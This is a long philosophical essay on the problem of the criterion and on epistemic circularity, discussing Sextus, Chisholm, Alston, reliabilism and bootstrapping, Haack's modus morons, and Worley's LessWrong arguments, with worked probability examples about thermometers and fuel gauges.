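Socrates wanted definitions most in ethics. If a moral claim is true when it coheres with what the members of a society believe, a historian who studies opinion in ancient Athens is collecting direct evidence about whether slavery there was wrong. Her task would not be simple, because some people in Athens opposed slavery, and Popper remarks that we know of them mostly from Aristotle's attacks. If the truth of moral claims instead depends on facts independent of anyone's opinion, her findings are at best indirect evidence, and widespread approval of slavery may show only that slave owners believed what suited them. On the first view, two societies that disagree can both be right. Popper answered relativists that when two parties disagree, at least one must be wrong.

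A theory of truth seldom settles such a dispute alone. A correspondence theorist could think that facts about what a society approves of make moral claims true, and then she would want the historian's evidence too. Popper compared standards with traffic rules, which people create by adopting them, whereas nobody makes a hypothesis true by adopting it. He still insisted that people can criticise a standard after they have adopted it. The philosopher Dale Dorsey has defended a coherence theory of truth specifically for ethics, which a person could combine with a different theory of truth for claims about bridges. Anyone who does so should expect to weigh other people's convictions differently when asking whether slavery was wrong than when asking what year a bridge opened.

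## Can any method of recognising truth be shown to work?

The woman who asked about the bridge could test the reliability of the council's archive by checking whether it gives the right dates for other bridges, but only if she already knows those dates. If she learned them from a local history, she has to ask whether that history is reliable, and if she learned them from the archive, she has not checked anything.

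The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* states the general difficulty as a pair of questions:

- Which propositions are true?
- How can we tell which propositions are true?

We seem to need a criterion to tell which propositions are true. But to check whether a criterion correctly sorts true propositions from false ones, we seem to need to know already which ones are true. This apparent circle is called the problem of the criterion. A definition of truth would not break it, because a definition says what it is for a proposition to be true but doesn't give us a way to find out whether a particular proposition is true.

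Roderick Chisholm, the American philosopher who did most to revive the problem, borrowed a comparison from Descartes in *The Problem of the Criterion* (1982). A person sorting apples knows how good ones look, feel and taste, but a person sorting beliefs has no such list of features to begin with. If she looked for a good method of choosing methods, she would have to ask how she knows that this method is good, and so on forever.

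Thermometers are a better analogy for beliefs than apples are. Suppose someone finds a box of old thermometers that give different readings, and she has no thermometer she already trusts. She would like to test them in water of a known temperature, but she needs an accurate thermometer to know the water's temperature.

### The Stoics and the sceptical Academy

The problem comes from *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, a handbook of scepticism by Sextus Empiricus, a Greek physician of the second or third century CE. He observed that philosophers disagree about whether there is a criterion of truth. To settle the disagreement they need an agreed criterion, but they cannot agree on one until they have settled the disagreement. Merely asserting a criterion gives nobody else a reason to accept it, and anyone who supports it with another criterion must then support that one too.

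Sextus was drawing on an older dispute between the Stoics and the sceptics who led Plato's Academy from the third century BCE. The dispute was about impressions, which are the ways things appear to a person, as when it looks to her as if there is a cup on the desk. Zeno of Citium, the founder of Stoicism, held that some impressions guarantee their own truth. Such an impression comes from something real, represents it accurately, and could not have come from anything else. If people have impressions like this and can recognise them, they escape the circle, because the same impression gives them both a truth and a way to tell that it is true.

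The Academic sceptic Arcesilaus replied that no impression is like this. He argued that for any true impression, a person could have a false one and be unable to tell the difference. Suppose I see Publius, who has an identical twin called Quintus, and correctly think "that is Publius". If Quintus had been standing there instead, I would have had the same impression and been wrong. The Academics also gave the examples of eggs that look alike, the marks that one seal leaves in different pieces of wax, and dreams.

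The Stoics answered that no two things are exactly alike, so a sufficiently practised observer could tell them apart. Cicero mentions poultry keepers on the island of Delos who could look at an egg and say which hen had laid it. Even if they could, such skill does not make the criterion work, because the observer has to detect the difference, and someone who wrongly thinks she has detected it can be just as confident as someone who has.

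Sphaerus, a Stoic, reportedly reached for a wax pomegranate at King Ptolemy's table. When the king accused him of accepting a false impression, he answered that he had accepted only that it was reasonable to think it was a pomegranate. His answer was sensible, but it gave up the guarantee of truth. The later Academic Carneades was content to do without a guarantee, and proposed that people act on impressions that seem persuasive and check them more carefully when more is at stake. For example, a man who sees a coil of rope in a dark room might prod it in case it is a snake. Most people do something close to this, but it leaves open how anyone could show that persuasive impressions are usually true.

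### Chisholm's three responses

Chisholm thought there were only three responses to the circle, and he called them particularism, methodism and scepticism. The box of thermometers can illustrate all three.

A particularist begins with particular things she takes herself to know. She knows that a bucket of melting ice is cold and that a kettle just off the boil is hot, so she rejects any thermometer that gives the ice a higher temperature than the kettle. If all the mercury thermometers pass this test, she may adopt the rule that mercury thermometers are accurate. A methodist starts with that rule, perhaps because she thinks mercury expands steadily as it warms, and uses it to decide how warm things are. If a mercury thermometer gives the ice 40 degrees and the kettle 10, she concludes that the ice is warmer. The sceptic says that nobody can trust a reading without a trustworthy thermometer,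 or trust a thermometer without a trustworthy reading, so she uses none of them.

Chisholm's main example of a methodist was John Locke, who held that a belief is credible only if it is suitably related to sense experience. But Locke never explained how he had arrived at this rule. Chisholm's examples of particularists were the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid and G. E. Moore. Moore would hold up a hand, say that he knew it was a hand, and reject any philosophical theory that implied otherwise.

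According to Chisholm, all three positions beg the question, because each assumes something the others dispute. The particularist assumes her list of known truths. If she defends it with a rule, she becomes a methodist, and if she defends it with more particular truths, she only makes the list longer. The methodist assumes her rule in the same way. The sceptic assumes that neither question can be answered independently of the other, and that people cannot answer two questions that depend on each other like this. Particularists and methodists deny the first assumption, and the sceptic has no argument that would convince them.

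That last charge is fair against someone who concludes that nobody can know anything. It is less fair against Sextus, who found the arguments for and against a criterion of truth equally persuasive and suspended judgment, without claiming that there is no criterion. Similarly, a person who puts the thermometers back because she cannot decide between them has neither claimed that they are impossible to test nor given anyone else a reason to stop testing them.

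Even if every response begs the question, Chisholm saw reasons to prefer particularism. He objected that methodists begin with a very broad generalisation and can give no reason for choosing that one. This is especially awkward for empiricists like Locke, who claim to proceed cautiously from experience. He also thought that the empiricists' rule rejects good beliefs along with bad ones. David Hume applied it strictly and was left knowing little beyond his own sensations, and nothing of trees or houses. Reid compared such philosophers to a traveller who follows a pleasant road until it ends in a coal pit. The traveller can tell that he took a wrong turning without a theory of navigation.

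Chisholm himself started with clear cases of knowledge and looked for rules that fit them. One rule, which he took from Augustine, is to trust the senses unless there is a reason for suspicion on a particular occasion, such as a memory of having taken a drug. He treated memory in the same way. He admitted that his first precise versions of these rules were too permissive, and he expected to correct them by comparing them with more cases. He kept something of the Stoic guarantee for axioms, which are necessary truths that nobody can understand without knowing that they are true, and for truths about a person's own present states of mind. If someone wishes she were on the moon, he thought, it must be evident to her that she wishes it. It can also be evident to her that she seems to see a cup, though she may be wrong about the cup.

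Chisholm offered little support for particularism beyond the remark that "we do know many things, after all." Robert Amico, who later wrote a book about the problem, objected that this just restates the particularist's assumption and that Chisholm had given no independent reason for rejecting the other two positions. Chisholm replied that particularists can at least produce a reasonable account of knowledge, whereas methodists and sceptics make no progress. He thought the problem has no solution, and he allowed that someone might yet find a better form of methodism.

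The appeal to progress is weaker than it looks, because an astrologer who starts from the horoscopes she thinks came true can also generalise from them and work out an elaborate theory. Chisholm would say that his starting cases are knowledge and hers are not, and he may well be right, but she would claim the opposite.

Particularism and methodism may not be different positions. In *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)*, Pickavance (2011) argued that anyone can turn a starting claim into a method and a method into a claim. Moore could replace "I know that I have hands" with a policy of rejecting every argument that concludes he does not know this, and still be a particularist. Locke's rule can be restated as the claim that only beliefs derived from the senses are knowledge. Pickavance also tried several ways of defining the difference between particular and general claims, and found that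 each one misclassified obvious examples.

Pickavance conceded that he had not ruled out every other way of distinguishing particularists from methodists. Thomas Kelly, whom he was criticising, thinks they differ by degree, according to how often they let a judgment about a case outweigh a general principle. That seems to describe a real difference between someone who discards a thermometer and someone who discards her belief that ice is cold. Still, Pickavance has a good point against anyone who hopes to beat the sceptic by conviction alone. A sceptic can hold to her strict standard for knowledge as firmly as Moore holds to his belief that he has a hand, and reject every argument against it.

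### Starting points that can change

Chisholm's particularist seems to hold on to her original list whatever happens. This can go wrong even with thermometers, because lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has just been in hot water. Paul Moser therefore begins with judgments about particular cases that he is prepared to revise. He uses them to find criteria, uses the criteria to correct the judgments, and continues until the judgments and criteria together explain as much as possible. But he still assumes that people may start with judgments about what is true before they have a criterion, which the sceptic denies.

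Ernest Sosa rejects a different assumption, that a person must know her method is reliable before she can know anything by using it. He distinguishes two levels of knowledge. A person has what he calls animal knowledge when reliable faculties give her a true belief, even if she has never thought about those faculties. She has reflective knowledge when she also understands how her belief came from a reliable source. For example, if her sense of warmth is reliable, she knows at the animal level that the ice is cold. She can then use that knowledge, along with many other things she knows, to work out when to trust her sense of warmth.

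This explains how knowledge could begin without a proof that any method works. But it depends on her faculties being reliable, and she cannot check this without using them. If they were unreliable, she would have no animal knowledge to build on, yet she might still construct an equally satisfying explanation of why they work so well.

Coherentists begin with both beliefs about particular cases and beliefs about criteria, and adjust each to fit the other. Suppose a hiker believes that her thermometer is accurate and that water always boils at the same temperature. In a mountain hut, the thermometer reads lower in boiling water than it did at home. She could give up either belief. If she also notices that potatoes take longer to cook in the hut, she has a reason to keep trusting the thermometer and give up the belief about boiling. Philosophers use the term "reflective equilibrium" for the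 balanced state that such adjustments aim to reach.

In 1994 Andrew Cling defended a version that accepts the sceptic's claim that neither question can be answered independently of the other, but he proposed answering both at once. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that particularists and methodists deny that the questions depend on each other, so Cling begs the question against them. Michael DePaul avoided this objection by taking no position on whether the questions depend on each other, but he still began with ordinary beliefs and assumed that they are worth adjusting. Both philosophers also assumed that fitting together counts in favour of a set of beliefs, although false beliefs can fit together too. Neither stayed satisfied with his answer. By 2009 Cling had moved to a sceptical position, and DePaul had accepted Chisholm's view that every response begs the question.

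Nicholas Rescher proposed testing criteria by their practical results. On his account, we adopt a method without first justifying it, apply it, see whether it helps us reach our goal, and then try to show that its success is connected with truth. A cook could test a thermometer this way by boiling jam to a certain reading and seeing whether it sets, provided she can tell whether jam has set. But if the thermometer always reads ten degrees low, she can learn by trial what reading to stop at, and the jam will be just as good. Her success is evidence that the thermometer is consistent, but not that it is accurate.

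Rescher relied on coherence, or how well all the pieces fit together, to get from success to truth. Amico concluded that Rescher was a methodist after all, because he had assumed from the outset that coherence is the right criterion. Rescher might not have minded, since he did not believe the problem has a solution in the ordinary sense and thought we could only "meet and overcome" it.

Earl Conee tries to start from how things seem rather than from beliefs. For example, it may seem to me that the ice is cold and that a good thermometer gives steady readings. Conee then looks for an equilibrium among these appearances, without assuming that any of them are true or that the process will end in knowledge. It might end with nothing seeming worth believing. Because he assumes so little, his proposal is the hardest to accuse of begging the question against the sceptic.

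Kevin McCain and William Rowley argue that the search for equilibrium is not itself a method that Conee has assumed. A driver can keep to a speed limit without knowing that there is one, and in the same way a person can adjust her views towards equilibrium without any belief about whether this is a good way to proceed. A drawback of their view is that it allows her to use the results later to support the method that produced them. Philosophers disagree about whether such support ever has any value. If it has none, Conee has only described what people do.

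Amico tried to dissolve the problem of the criterion instead of answering it. On his view, a philosophical problem exists for someone only while she has reasonable doubts about how to answer a question. When she realises that nobody can make a square circle, she stops wondering how to make one. Likewise, he argued, once she realises that no answer to the problem of the criterion could be justified to the sceptic, her doubt should disappear.

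Sharon Ryan objected that this concedes everything to the sceptic, and Amico replied that the sceptic cannot justify her position to the others either. Cling's objection seems stronger. He says the problem does not depend on an argument with a sceptic, because it arises from a conflict among things we all find plausible. The comparison with square circles is also misleading. Someone who learns that nobody can draw a square circle has nothing left to find out, but the owner of the thermometers still wants to know how warm the water is.

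### Worley's fundamental uncertainty

The circle is also discussed outside academic philosophy, as in Gordon Seidoh Worley's *The Problem of the Criterion* (2021), a post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning. In his example, someone defines a certain kind of sandwich as exactly three inches tall and then measures one with a ruler. She can still ask how she knows that the ruler is right, or that her eyes and brain are reading it correctly. Worley argued that such questions always end in the circle, and that people get out of it only by assuming something they cannot justify. In his view they choose assumptions that serve some purpose, and he concluded that all knowledge depends on purposes.

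He wrote that for most people the purpose should usually be to predict what they will observe, so he did not mean that people may believe whatever they like. He developed the argument in a book, *Fundamental Uncertainty* (2026), and restated it in a later post, *The Origin of Uncertainty*. In the post, he traces what people care about to the goals of survival and reproduction that evolution gave them, and says that truth is grounded in care. In his view, uncertainty comes from having to make unjustifiable assumptions at all, and not only from limited time and poor instruments.

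In the longest comment on Worley's post, a reader objected that Worley had treated several problems as one. One of them is how anyone can know anything with certainty. Taken as that problem, the circle threatens only certainty. This does not worry Bayesians, who measure belief in probabilities, revise them as evidence comes in, and never expected to be certain of anything.

This is a strong objection. People who begin with different probabilities often come to agree. In *Fundamental Uncertainty: Alternate Framework and Pointwise Reduction*, the reviewer S.K. gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. After enough flips, two people will have nearly the same opinion of the coin unless one of them started out extremely confident. But they already agree on how the coin landed and what each flip is evidence for. Without that agreement, more evidence may not help them agree about the coin.

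Suppose that a thermometer shows 25 degrees every time someone puts it into the same tub of water. Perhaps it is accurate and the water is at 25 degrees, or perhaps it reads five degrees high and the water is at 20. By Bayes' theorem, the observer should multiply her prior odds on these hypotheses by the probability of the reading under the first divided by its probability under the second. Both hypotheses make a reading of 25 equally probable, so this ratio is 1, and even a thousand such readings don't change her odds. If she started at nine to one in favour of the accurate thermometer and a friend started at even odds, both should keep the odds they started with. She could test the thermometer in melting ice, but only if she is already fairly confident about the temperature of melting ice. Giving up certainty therefore makes the problem less alarming, but she still needs some prior beliefs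 to start from.

The commenter's other main point was that the endless demand for reasons is a problem only for foundationalists, who want every belief to rest on secure foundations. Suppose we require that every belief has a reason, that reasons never run in a circle, and that they never go on forever. If we trace any belief back to its reason, then to the reason for that, and so on, we either reach a belief with no reason, return to one we have already passed, or never stop. No set of beliefs can meet all three requirements, so failing to meet them is not a special defect of human knowledge. Cling describes nearly the same conflict as a "paradox of reasons". The proof does not show which requirement to relax, and people who allow circles still need to distinguish good ones from bad ones. The commenter admitted that he knew of no ready test for this.

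Other readers questioned the appeal to purpose. One pointed out that all reasoning needs a basis but not all of it needs a goal, since a person can prove theorems in arithmetic without wanting to achieve anything by it. Another, TAG, said that usefulness is a good guide where we can measure success, as in prediction. But nobody can measure in the same way whether a successful theory correctly describes what lies behind the observations. In *Review of Fundamental Uncertainty*, TAG added that uncertainty varies widely. Answers to ethical questions, for example, are much less certain than many practical predictions, even if the same circularity affects both.

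S.K. accepts most of what Worley says about the circle and about practical assumptions, but denies that truth depends on what people care about. He says that people know more about the things they have bothered to investigate, but that this is a fact about their knowledge rather than about truth. This seems right. A nurse needs a more accurate thermometer than a cook does, so their purposes affect which thermometer each should trust, but not whether the patient has a fever, just as nobody's purposes affect when the bridge opened. Worley's argument supports a claim about how people choose their assumptions, but he needs a further argument to show that truth itself depends on what they care about.

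In *The Uncertainty That Matters Isn't Fundamental*, the LessWrong user jimmy applied Worley's argument to itself. If the circle makes everything uncertain, then nobody can be sure which uncertainties are fundamental and which would disappear with more investigation. People who call a dispute fundamentally uncertain may just be excusing themselves from looking further. One of his examples is whether someone who finds a wallet may keep part of the money as a fee. People could investigate this seemingly pure disagreement about values by comparing towns with different customs and asking which they would rather live in.

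Worley replied that he largely agreed. He wrote that fundamental uncertainty is rarely a good basis for decisions and becomes dangerous if it stops people from thinking. He still thought it was worth knowing about for people like himself, who are strongly drawn to the idea of understanding everything and might otherwise imagine certainty where there is none.

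## What justifies relying on the senses, memory and reasoning?

To find the bridge's date in the council's minutes, the woman has to see the page, remember what she is looking for, and reason from what she reads. If her eyes or memory often misled her, consulting more archives would not help much, because she would use the same eyes and memory in each. An optician can test her sight, but the optician also relies on sight to read the results.

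An argument is epistemically circular if it uses a source of belief to support the claim that the same source is reliable. In *Epistemic Circularity* (1986), William Alston looked for an argument for trusting the senses that avoids this circularity, and found none.

### Testing the senses with the senses

For Alston, sense perception is reliable if it mostly produces true beliefs in the kinds of situation people normally meet. The simplest argument that it is reliable appeals to its track record. Suppose a man looks out of his kitchen window and correctly believes there is a goldfinch outside. Someone collects a large sample of such beliefs, finds that 97 per cent of them are true, and concludes that perception is reliable. But she had to use perception herself to check whether there was a goldfinch. A camera would not avoid the problem, because somebody has to look at the photographs or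 read the output of a machine that analyses them. Alston even imagined a science of ecology exact enough to work out where a goldfinch must be, as astronomers located Neptune before anyone had seen it. Ecologists would still need observations to develop the science and to apply it to the man's garden.

Less direct arguments have the same problem. People who rely on their senses can predict and control events, and independent observers usually agree. But we have to look to find out whether a prediction came true, and listen to observers to find out whether they agree. Another argument is that people with unreliable senses could not have a common language, and so could not ask whether their senses are reliable. Alston answered that, for all we can tell without observation, people might be born with a common language.

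These arguments are circular, even though their conclusion is not among their premises. If someone keeps asking the arguer why she accepts the premises, she eventually has to say that her senses are reliable, which is what she set out to show. Alston thought it plausible that memory, introspection (awareness of one's own mind) and reasoning are in the same position.

Alston did not claim to have proved that every argument for trusting the senses must be circular. Descartes, for example, tried to avoid relying on the senses by arguing from reason alone that a perfect God would not have given him deceptive faculties, but few philosophers now accept his proof that such a God exists. In a chapter called *Epistemic Circularity*, Alvin Plantinga, who criticised Alston on other points, wrote that Alston had come as close to establishing his conclusion about the senses as philosophers ever get.

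Alston thought that a circular argument can justify its conclusion. Suppose a person is justified in believing that there is a tree in front of her whenever it looks that way and she has no reason for doubt. She then doesn't first need to believe that her senses are reliable, so she can use what she sees as evidence that they are. The argument would not persuade someone who really distrusted the senses, because that person would reject its premises. Nor could she use it to show that she was justified at every step, because she would soon have to assume what she set out to show. Alston compared justifying a belief to tying something down with a rope. We can tie down any belief, but we cannot also tie down every rope, because each one would need another rope to hold it.

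He put the weakness more bluntly in a 1993 book. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, he complained that such an argument offers "a stone instead of bread", because a crystal-ball gazer can argue the same way. The gazer can look up the ball's record in the ball itself, and if the ball is reliable, that record shows that it is reliable. People ask about reliability to find out which sources to trust, but this argument can be made for all of them.

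### Carrying on with established practices

In *Religious Diversity and Perceptual Knowledge of God*, Alston (1988) contrasted perception with the use of mercury thermometers. We can check a thermometer because we have other ways of finding out how warm something is, but we can't check perception as a whole because we have no other access to the physical world. If we check a practice against its own results, it "can easily score 100%", because each result is compared with itself. Alston therefore tried to defend such practices on practical grounds.

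No basic practice of forming beliefs can pass a non-circular test, and nobody can give up all such practices. Alston concluded that the rational course is to accept the socially established ones until something counts against them. It would count against a practice if its results massively and persistently contradicted one another, or if it conflicted with a more firmly established practice. A practice can also gain some support from its own results. People who rely on perception make predictions that further perception confirms, whereas people who read tea leaves have no comparable success even by their own account. Alston thought perception's success far from trivial, because perception might have failed to produce it, though it is not independent evidence.

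The usual objection is that a practical reason for holding a belief need not be a reason to think it true. A patient may recover faster if she believes she will recover, but that benefit is not evidence that she will. A sceptic could agree that people should go on using their eyes and still deny that this justifies their beliefs. Alston's own subject shows that a practice being established is at best a weak sign that the beliefs it produces are true. He wanted to defend Christians who form beliefs about God through religious experience, and he granted that other religions have established practices of the same kind that lead to incompatible beliefs, at most one of which can be true.

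Alston (1995), in *Reply to Critics*, wrote that he was "disposed to ditch" the practical argument, partly because of Plantinga's questions. A person can find out which practices are established only by looking, listening and remembering, so the argument never provided the neutral standpoint he had hoped for. He proposed the simpler view that every inquiry begins with the ways of forming beliefs that we already have, and that we can then remove contradictions and, in extreme cases, give up a practice. This seems an accurate description of how people proceed, but it gives no reason to think that the practices they begin with are reliable.

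### Reasons to begin with trust

Two centuries earlier, Thomas Reid had objected to how philosophers chose which abilities to doubt. Descartes trusted his senses only after using reasoning to prove that God exists. Derek Brookes explains Reid's reply in his editor's introduction to Reid's *An Inquiry into the Human Mind on the Principles of Common Sense* (1764). If we may rely on reasoning without first showing that it is reliable, we may rely on the senses in the same way. If we must show that an ability is reliable before using it, we cannot use reasoning to prove anything, including that God exists.

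Reid, a former minister, compared perception and reasoning to goods from the same workshop. If their maker had given him one faulty article, he saw no reason to trust the other. An atheist can adapt the argument by attributing both abilities to natural selection. But a common origin does not guarantee equal reliability, and most people are much better at judging which of two trees is nearer than at judging probabilities. A sceptic could also accept the argument and distrust both abilities equally.

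Reid thought that nobody could really stop forming beliefs, because doing so is largely involuntary, like breathing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Reid*, he also held that common sense needs no positive argument once we have seen that the alternatives are no more likely to be true. One alternative is Descartes' hypothesis that a demon makes us believe in a world very different from the real one. Reid's position puts the burden of proof on the sceptic, which isn't obviously right, because a careful person normally suspends judgment between two equally likely hypotheses.

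Reid listed among his first principles that the things we distinctly perceive really exist and are as we perceive them to be. He took such principles to be self-evident, although this one could have been false, unlike "all triangles have three angles". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says he credited our knowledge of first principles to a special faculty of common sense, and raises the question of how we know this faculty is reliable. If we know it through common sense itself, Reid is in an awkward position, because he ridiculed the idea of finding out whether a man is honest by asking him.

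Chisholm's rule makes a smaller claim, which Sider summarises in *Chisholm* as the view that perception and memory are innocent until proven guilty. Courts presume innocence partly because punishing an innocent person is so bad, and there is no such reason for presuming that an instrument works. Someone who applies the presumption to memory but not to crystal balls therefore needs to explain the difference.

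The American philosopher Michael Huemer argued in *Skepticism and the Veil of Perception* (2001) that if something seems true to a person and she has no reason to doubt it, she has at least some justification for believing it. Things can seem true in perception, in memory or in thought, as when it seems that two and two must make four. A crystal-ball gazer who sees only a blur and infers that a stranger is coming gets no such support from how things look. Huemer also argued that nearly everyone's beliefs, including his critics', depend on how things seem, so someone who denies that this can justify a belief leaves her own denial unjustified.

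Peter Markie objected with an example of two prospectors looking at the same nugget. It seems to be gold to one because he has learned to recognise gold, and to the other because he badly wants to be rich. Under Huemer's principle, the second prospector also has some justification for believing it is gold, provided he doesn't realise that his desire makes it seem so. Many philosophers find that too generous. If Huemer's argument against his critics works, it shows that they have nothing better to rely on than how things seem, but not that things are usually as they seem.

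Crispin Wright accepted that trust in the senses comes before any evidence for it. He was developing an idea from Ludwig Wittgenstein's last notebooks, which compare some propositions to the hinges that must stay put for a door to turn. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wittgenstein thought that nobody can know or justify such propositions. Wright argued in 2004 that people are nevertheless entitled to take them for granted. This entitlement is a kind of justification that doesn't require collecting evidence. Because it doesn't come from perception or reasoning, it needs no further support, and the demand for reasons can stop there.

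Wright mainly argues that refusing to take anything for granted would lead to "cognitive paralysis". Duncan Pritchard replied that this, too, is a practical reason. A lost hiker may have to assume that the path leads to a village, but that does not make the path more likely to lead to one.

### Reliabilism and the fuel gauge

Reliabilists think that most of these philosophers ask too much of the believer. They hold that a belief is justified if a sufficiently reliable process produced it, even if the person knows nothing about that process. A small child who sees a dog can know that there is a dog in front of her without having any beliefs about eyesight.

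Alston argued that looking at a tree in good light can justify a belief even if the person isn't also justified in thinking that beliefs formed this way are generally true. If that were required too, it would be arbitrary not to ask whether this larger set of conditions is reliable, and whether she is justified in thinking so, and so on forever. At some point it has to be enough that the conditions hold, and Alston saw no reason not to stop at the original ones.

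Reliabilism has the same drawback as Sosa's account of animal knowledge, which is that a person whose senses were unreliable might never notice. Richard Fumerton's stronger complaint was that the theory lets people use perception to justify the reliability of perception, which he called "blatant, indeed pathetic, circularity".

In 2000 Jonathan Vogel made the complaint vivid with an example that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Roxanne's car has a highly reliable fuel gauge, and she believes whatever it shows, although she has no idea whether it is reliable. One day she decides to find out:

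1. She looks at the gauge and sees that it shows a full tank.
2. Because she trusts the gauge, she believes that the tank is full.
3. She notes that on this occasion the gauge was right.
4. She repeats this on many days, with many different readings, and notes each time that the gauge was right.
5. She concludes that the gauge is reliable.

Roxanne's eyesight and gauge are reliable, and suppose that generalising from a large sample is too. Reliabilism then seems to imply that she now knows her gauge is reliable, even though she has never checked it against anything. Vogel called the procedure bootstrapping and thought that any theory that allows it must be wrong.

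Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem affects every theory on which a source can give us knowledge before we know that the source is reliable, including Sosa's as well as reliabilism. We can avoid the problem by requiring people to know first that a source is reliable, but then we return to the circle described in the previous section, where nobody can begin to acquire knowledge. Coherentists say that we gain knowledge from a source and knowledge of its reliability at the same time, once our beliefs fit together well enough. James Van Cleve replied that Roxanne could still follow the same steps and would gain knowledge just as easily.

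Roxanne's test fails for the same reason as checking a thermometer by rereading it in the same tub of water. She compares the gauge's reading with a belief she took from that reading, so the two would always agree, even if the gauge were useless.

Suppose she buys a dipstick that is right 95 per cent of the time, and uses both instruments to answer one yes-or-no question, whether the tank is more than half full. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. The instruments agree when both are right or both are wrong. The probability that they agree on any one check is then

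- 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, if the gauge is right 95 per cent of the time;
- 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5, if the gauge is right half the time.

If they agree in all ten checks, the probability of this result is 0.905¹⁰, or about 0.369, on the first hypothesis and 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, on the second. The result is therefore about 377 times as likely if the gauge is good. If Roxanne initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely, she should now be more than 99 per cent confident that the gauge is good.

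This calculation assumes that the dipstick works. If the dipstick were right only half the time, it would agree with any gauge half the time, and ten agreements would again be no evidence about the gauge. But Roxanne doesn't need to be certain of the dipstick. If she thinks it equally likely to be right 95 per cent of the time or only half the time, ten agreements still favour the good gauge by about 189 to 1. She does need some prior reason to think it unlikely that both instruments are nearly always wrong. If someone had wired the gauge backwards and marked the dipstick upside down, so that each was wrong 95 per cent of the time, they would agree on 90.5 per cent of checks, exactly as often as if each were right 95 per cent of the time.

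The same arithmetic helps show what a circular test of the senses can achieve. Suppose a man looks twice at each of ten distant figures, judging each time whether it is a person or a post. If his eyesight is right 95 per cent of the time and his errors are independent, each pair of judgments agrees with probability 0.905. If he is only guessing, the probability is 0.5. Ten matching pairs are therefore strong evidence that he isn't guessing, even though he used his eyes and memory to collect it, but they don't rule out a fault that makes him mistake posts for people and people for posts every time. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alvin Goldman made the related point that if vision were randomly unreliable, it would produce so many contradictions that we would stop believing in it.

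Reliabilists can use this difference to answer Vogel. Roxanne's procedure would approve any gauge, so it is not a reliable way to tell whether a gauge is good, even if each of its steps is reliable. The man's test could have given an unfavourable result. This answer seems right about the gauge, and it explains why successful predictions support trusting the senses more than consulting a crystal ball about itself supports trusting the crystal ball. It does not address the possibility of systematic error, against which people still have only the kinds of reason that Reid, Huemer and Wright gave.

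Circular arguments cannot persuade a doubter, and some philosophers, including Markie and James Pryor, think this is their only fault. Michael Bergmann points out that they also cannot remove a person's own doubts. Someone who suspects that she is colour-blind, for example, cannot reassure herself by looking at more colours. But neither limitation explains why Roxanne's test is worthless, since she has no doubts and is not trying to persuade anyone.

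### Defending reasoning by reasoning

Roxanne also assumed that what holds for a large sample will hold in general. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume asked what supports this kind of reasoning, which philosophers call induction. Bread has nourished people until now, and we expect the next loaf to do the same because we assume that cases we haven't observed will resemble those we have. Logic alone cannot prove this assumption, because supposing that nature will change involves no contradiction. If we argue that the assumption will continue to hold because it has held so far, we are using it to support itself. Hume concluded that people reason in this way from habit, though he never suggested that they should stop.

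A bad rule can support itself just as well. Suppose a gambler always expects the opposite of what has happened so far. He has lost every bet, but he can argue that his rule has always failed, so by the same rule it should now succeed. Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, offered a practical defence of induction much like Alston's defence of perception. He argued that if any method of prediction works consistently, people who use induction will eventually discover this from the method's record, so they have nothing to lose by using induction, though this does not show that any method will work.

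Deductive reasoning may seem safer, because the conclusion of a valid argument cannot be false if its premises are true. Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895) showed how hard it is to make someone accept even a valid argument. The Tortoise accepts that (A) things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that (B) two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but not yet that (Z) those sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to grant that (C) if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C but still doesn't accept Z, and points out that Achilles now needs the premise that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Achilles keeps adding premises and never reaches the end.

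Philosophers usually conclude that a rule of inference is not another premise. A person who accepts the premises must also be ready to draw the conclusion, and adding more statements cannot replace that readiness. People therefore have to use reasoning before they can defend it.

The British philosopher Susan Haack asked in "The Justification of Deduction" (1976) whether such a defence is worth anything. Her example was modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer B from "if A then B" and A. Suppose that "if A then B" and A are both true. By logicians' definition of "if", if they are both true, then B is true. So B is true, and the rule never leads from truths to a falsehood. But this defence itself uses modus ponens to conclude that B is true.

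Haack then defended a bad rule, which she called modus morons, in the same way. It allows us to infer A from "if A then B" and B. If the bridge opened in 1932, it is older than the station, and it is older than the station, so by this rule it opened in 1932. That is a mistake, because the bridge could have opened in 1940 and the station in 1960. The defence of the rule runs as follows:

1. Suppose that "if A then B" and B are both true.
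2. By the meaning of "if", if A is true, then B is true whenever "if A then B" is.
3. Since B is true by supposition, the second half of step 2 holds: B is true whenever "if A then B" is.
4. From steps 2 and 3, modus morons allows us to infer that A is true.
5. So the rule leads from truths to a truth.

Someone who already relied on modus morons would find nothing wrong with this. We can reject the rule because of the bridge and the station, but we have to reason deductively to see that they are a counterexample. Haack concluded that deduction faces the same dilemma as induction. An inductive defence would be too weak, since it could show at most that valid arguments usually lead to truths, and a deductive defence would be circular.

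Reid would have welcomed the result, since it removes Descartes's reason for treating reasoning as more secure than the senses. The grounds for trusting the senses also apply fairly well to reasoning. A reliabilist can say that modus ponens gives us knowledge because it preserves truth, and Huemer can say that the step to the conclusion seems right and nobody has found a reason to doubt it. A sceptic about reasoning is in a weaker position than a sceptic about the senses, because she has to reason to argue for her view.

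### Popper's search for errors

Popper thought the search for trustworthy foundations was a mistake. In a 1960 lecture, *On Sources of Knowledge and Ignorance*, he said that knowledge has many sources but none of them has authority. He compared asking which sources are best with asking who should rule. People who ask who should rule expect to hear of some ideal ruler, but he thought they would do better to ask how to organise institutions so that bad rulers cannot do much damage. Similarly, he wanted to replace the question about sources with the question of how we can hope to detect and eliminate error.

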